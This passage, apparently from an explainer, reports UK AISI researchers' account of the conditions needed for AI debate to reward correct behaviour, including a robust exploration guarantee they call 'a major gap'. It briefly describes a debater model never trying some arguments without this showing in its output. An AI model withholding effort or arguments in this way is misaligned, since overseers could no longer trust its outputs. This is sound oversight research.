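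Buhl and her co-authors work at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which lists such guarantees among the conditions for debate to reward the right behaviour. The others are good human judgement and a way to handle arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. Meeting all these conditions wouldn't be enough in high-stakes settings, where one bad decision could cause serious harm before the next update.

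Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get a robust exploration guarantee and call this "a major gap" in their argument. They expect a solution to need new methods for examining the network's internals, since a debater's arguments alone may not reveal which arguments it never tries.
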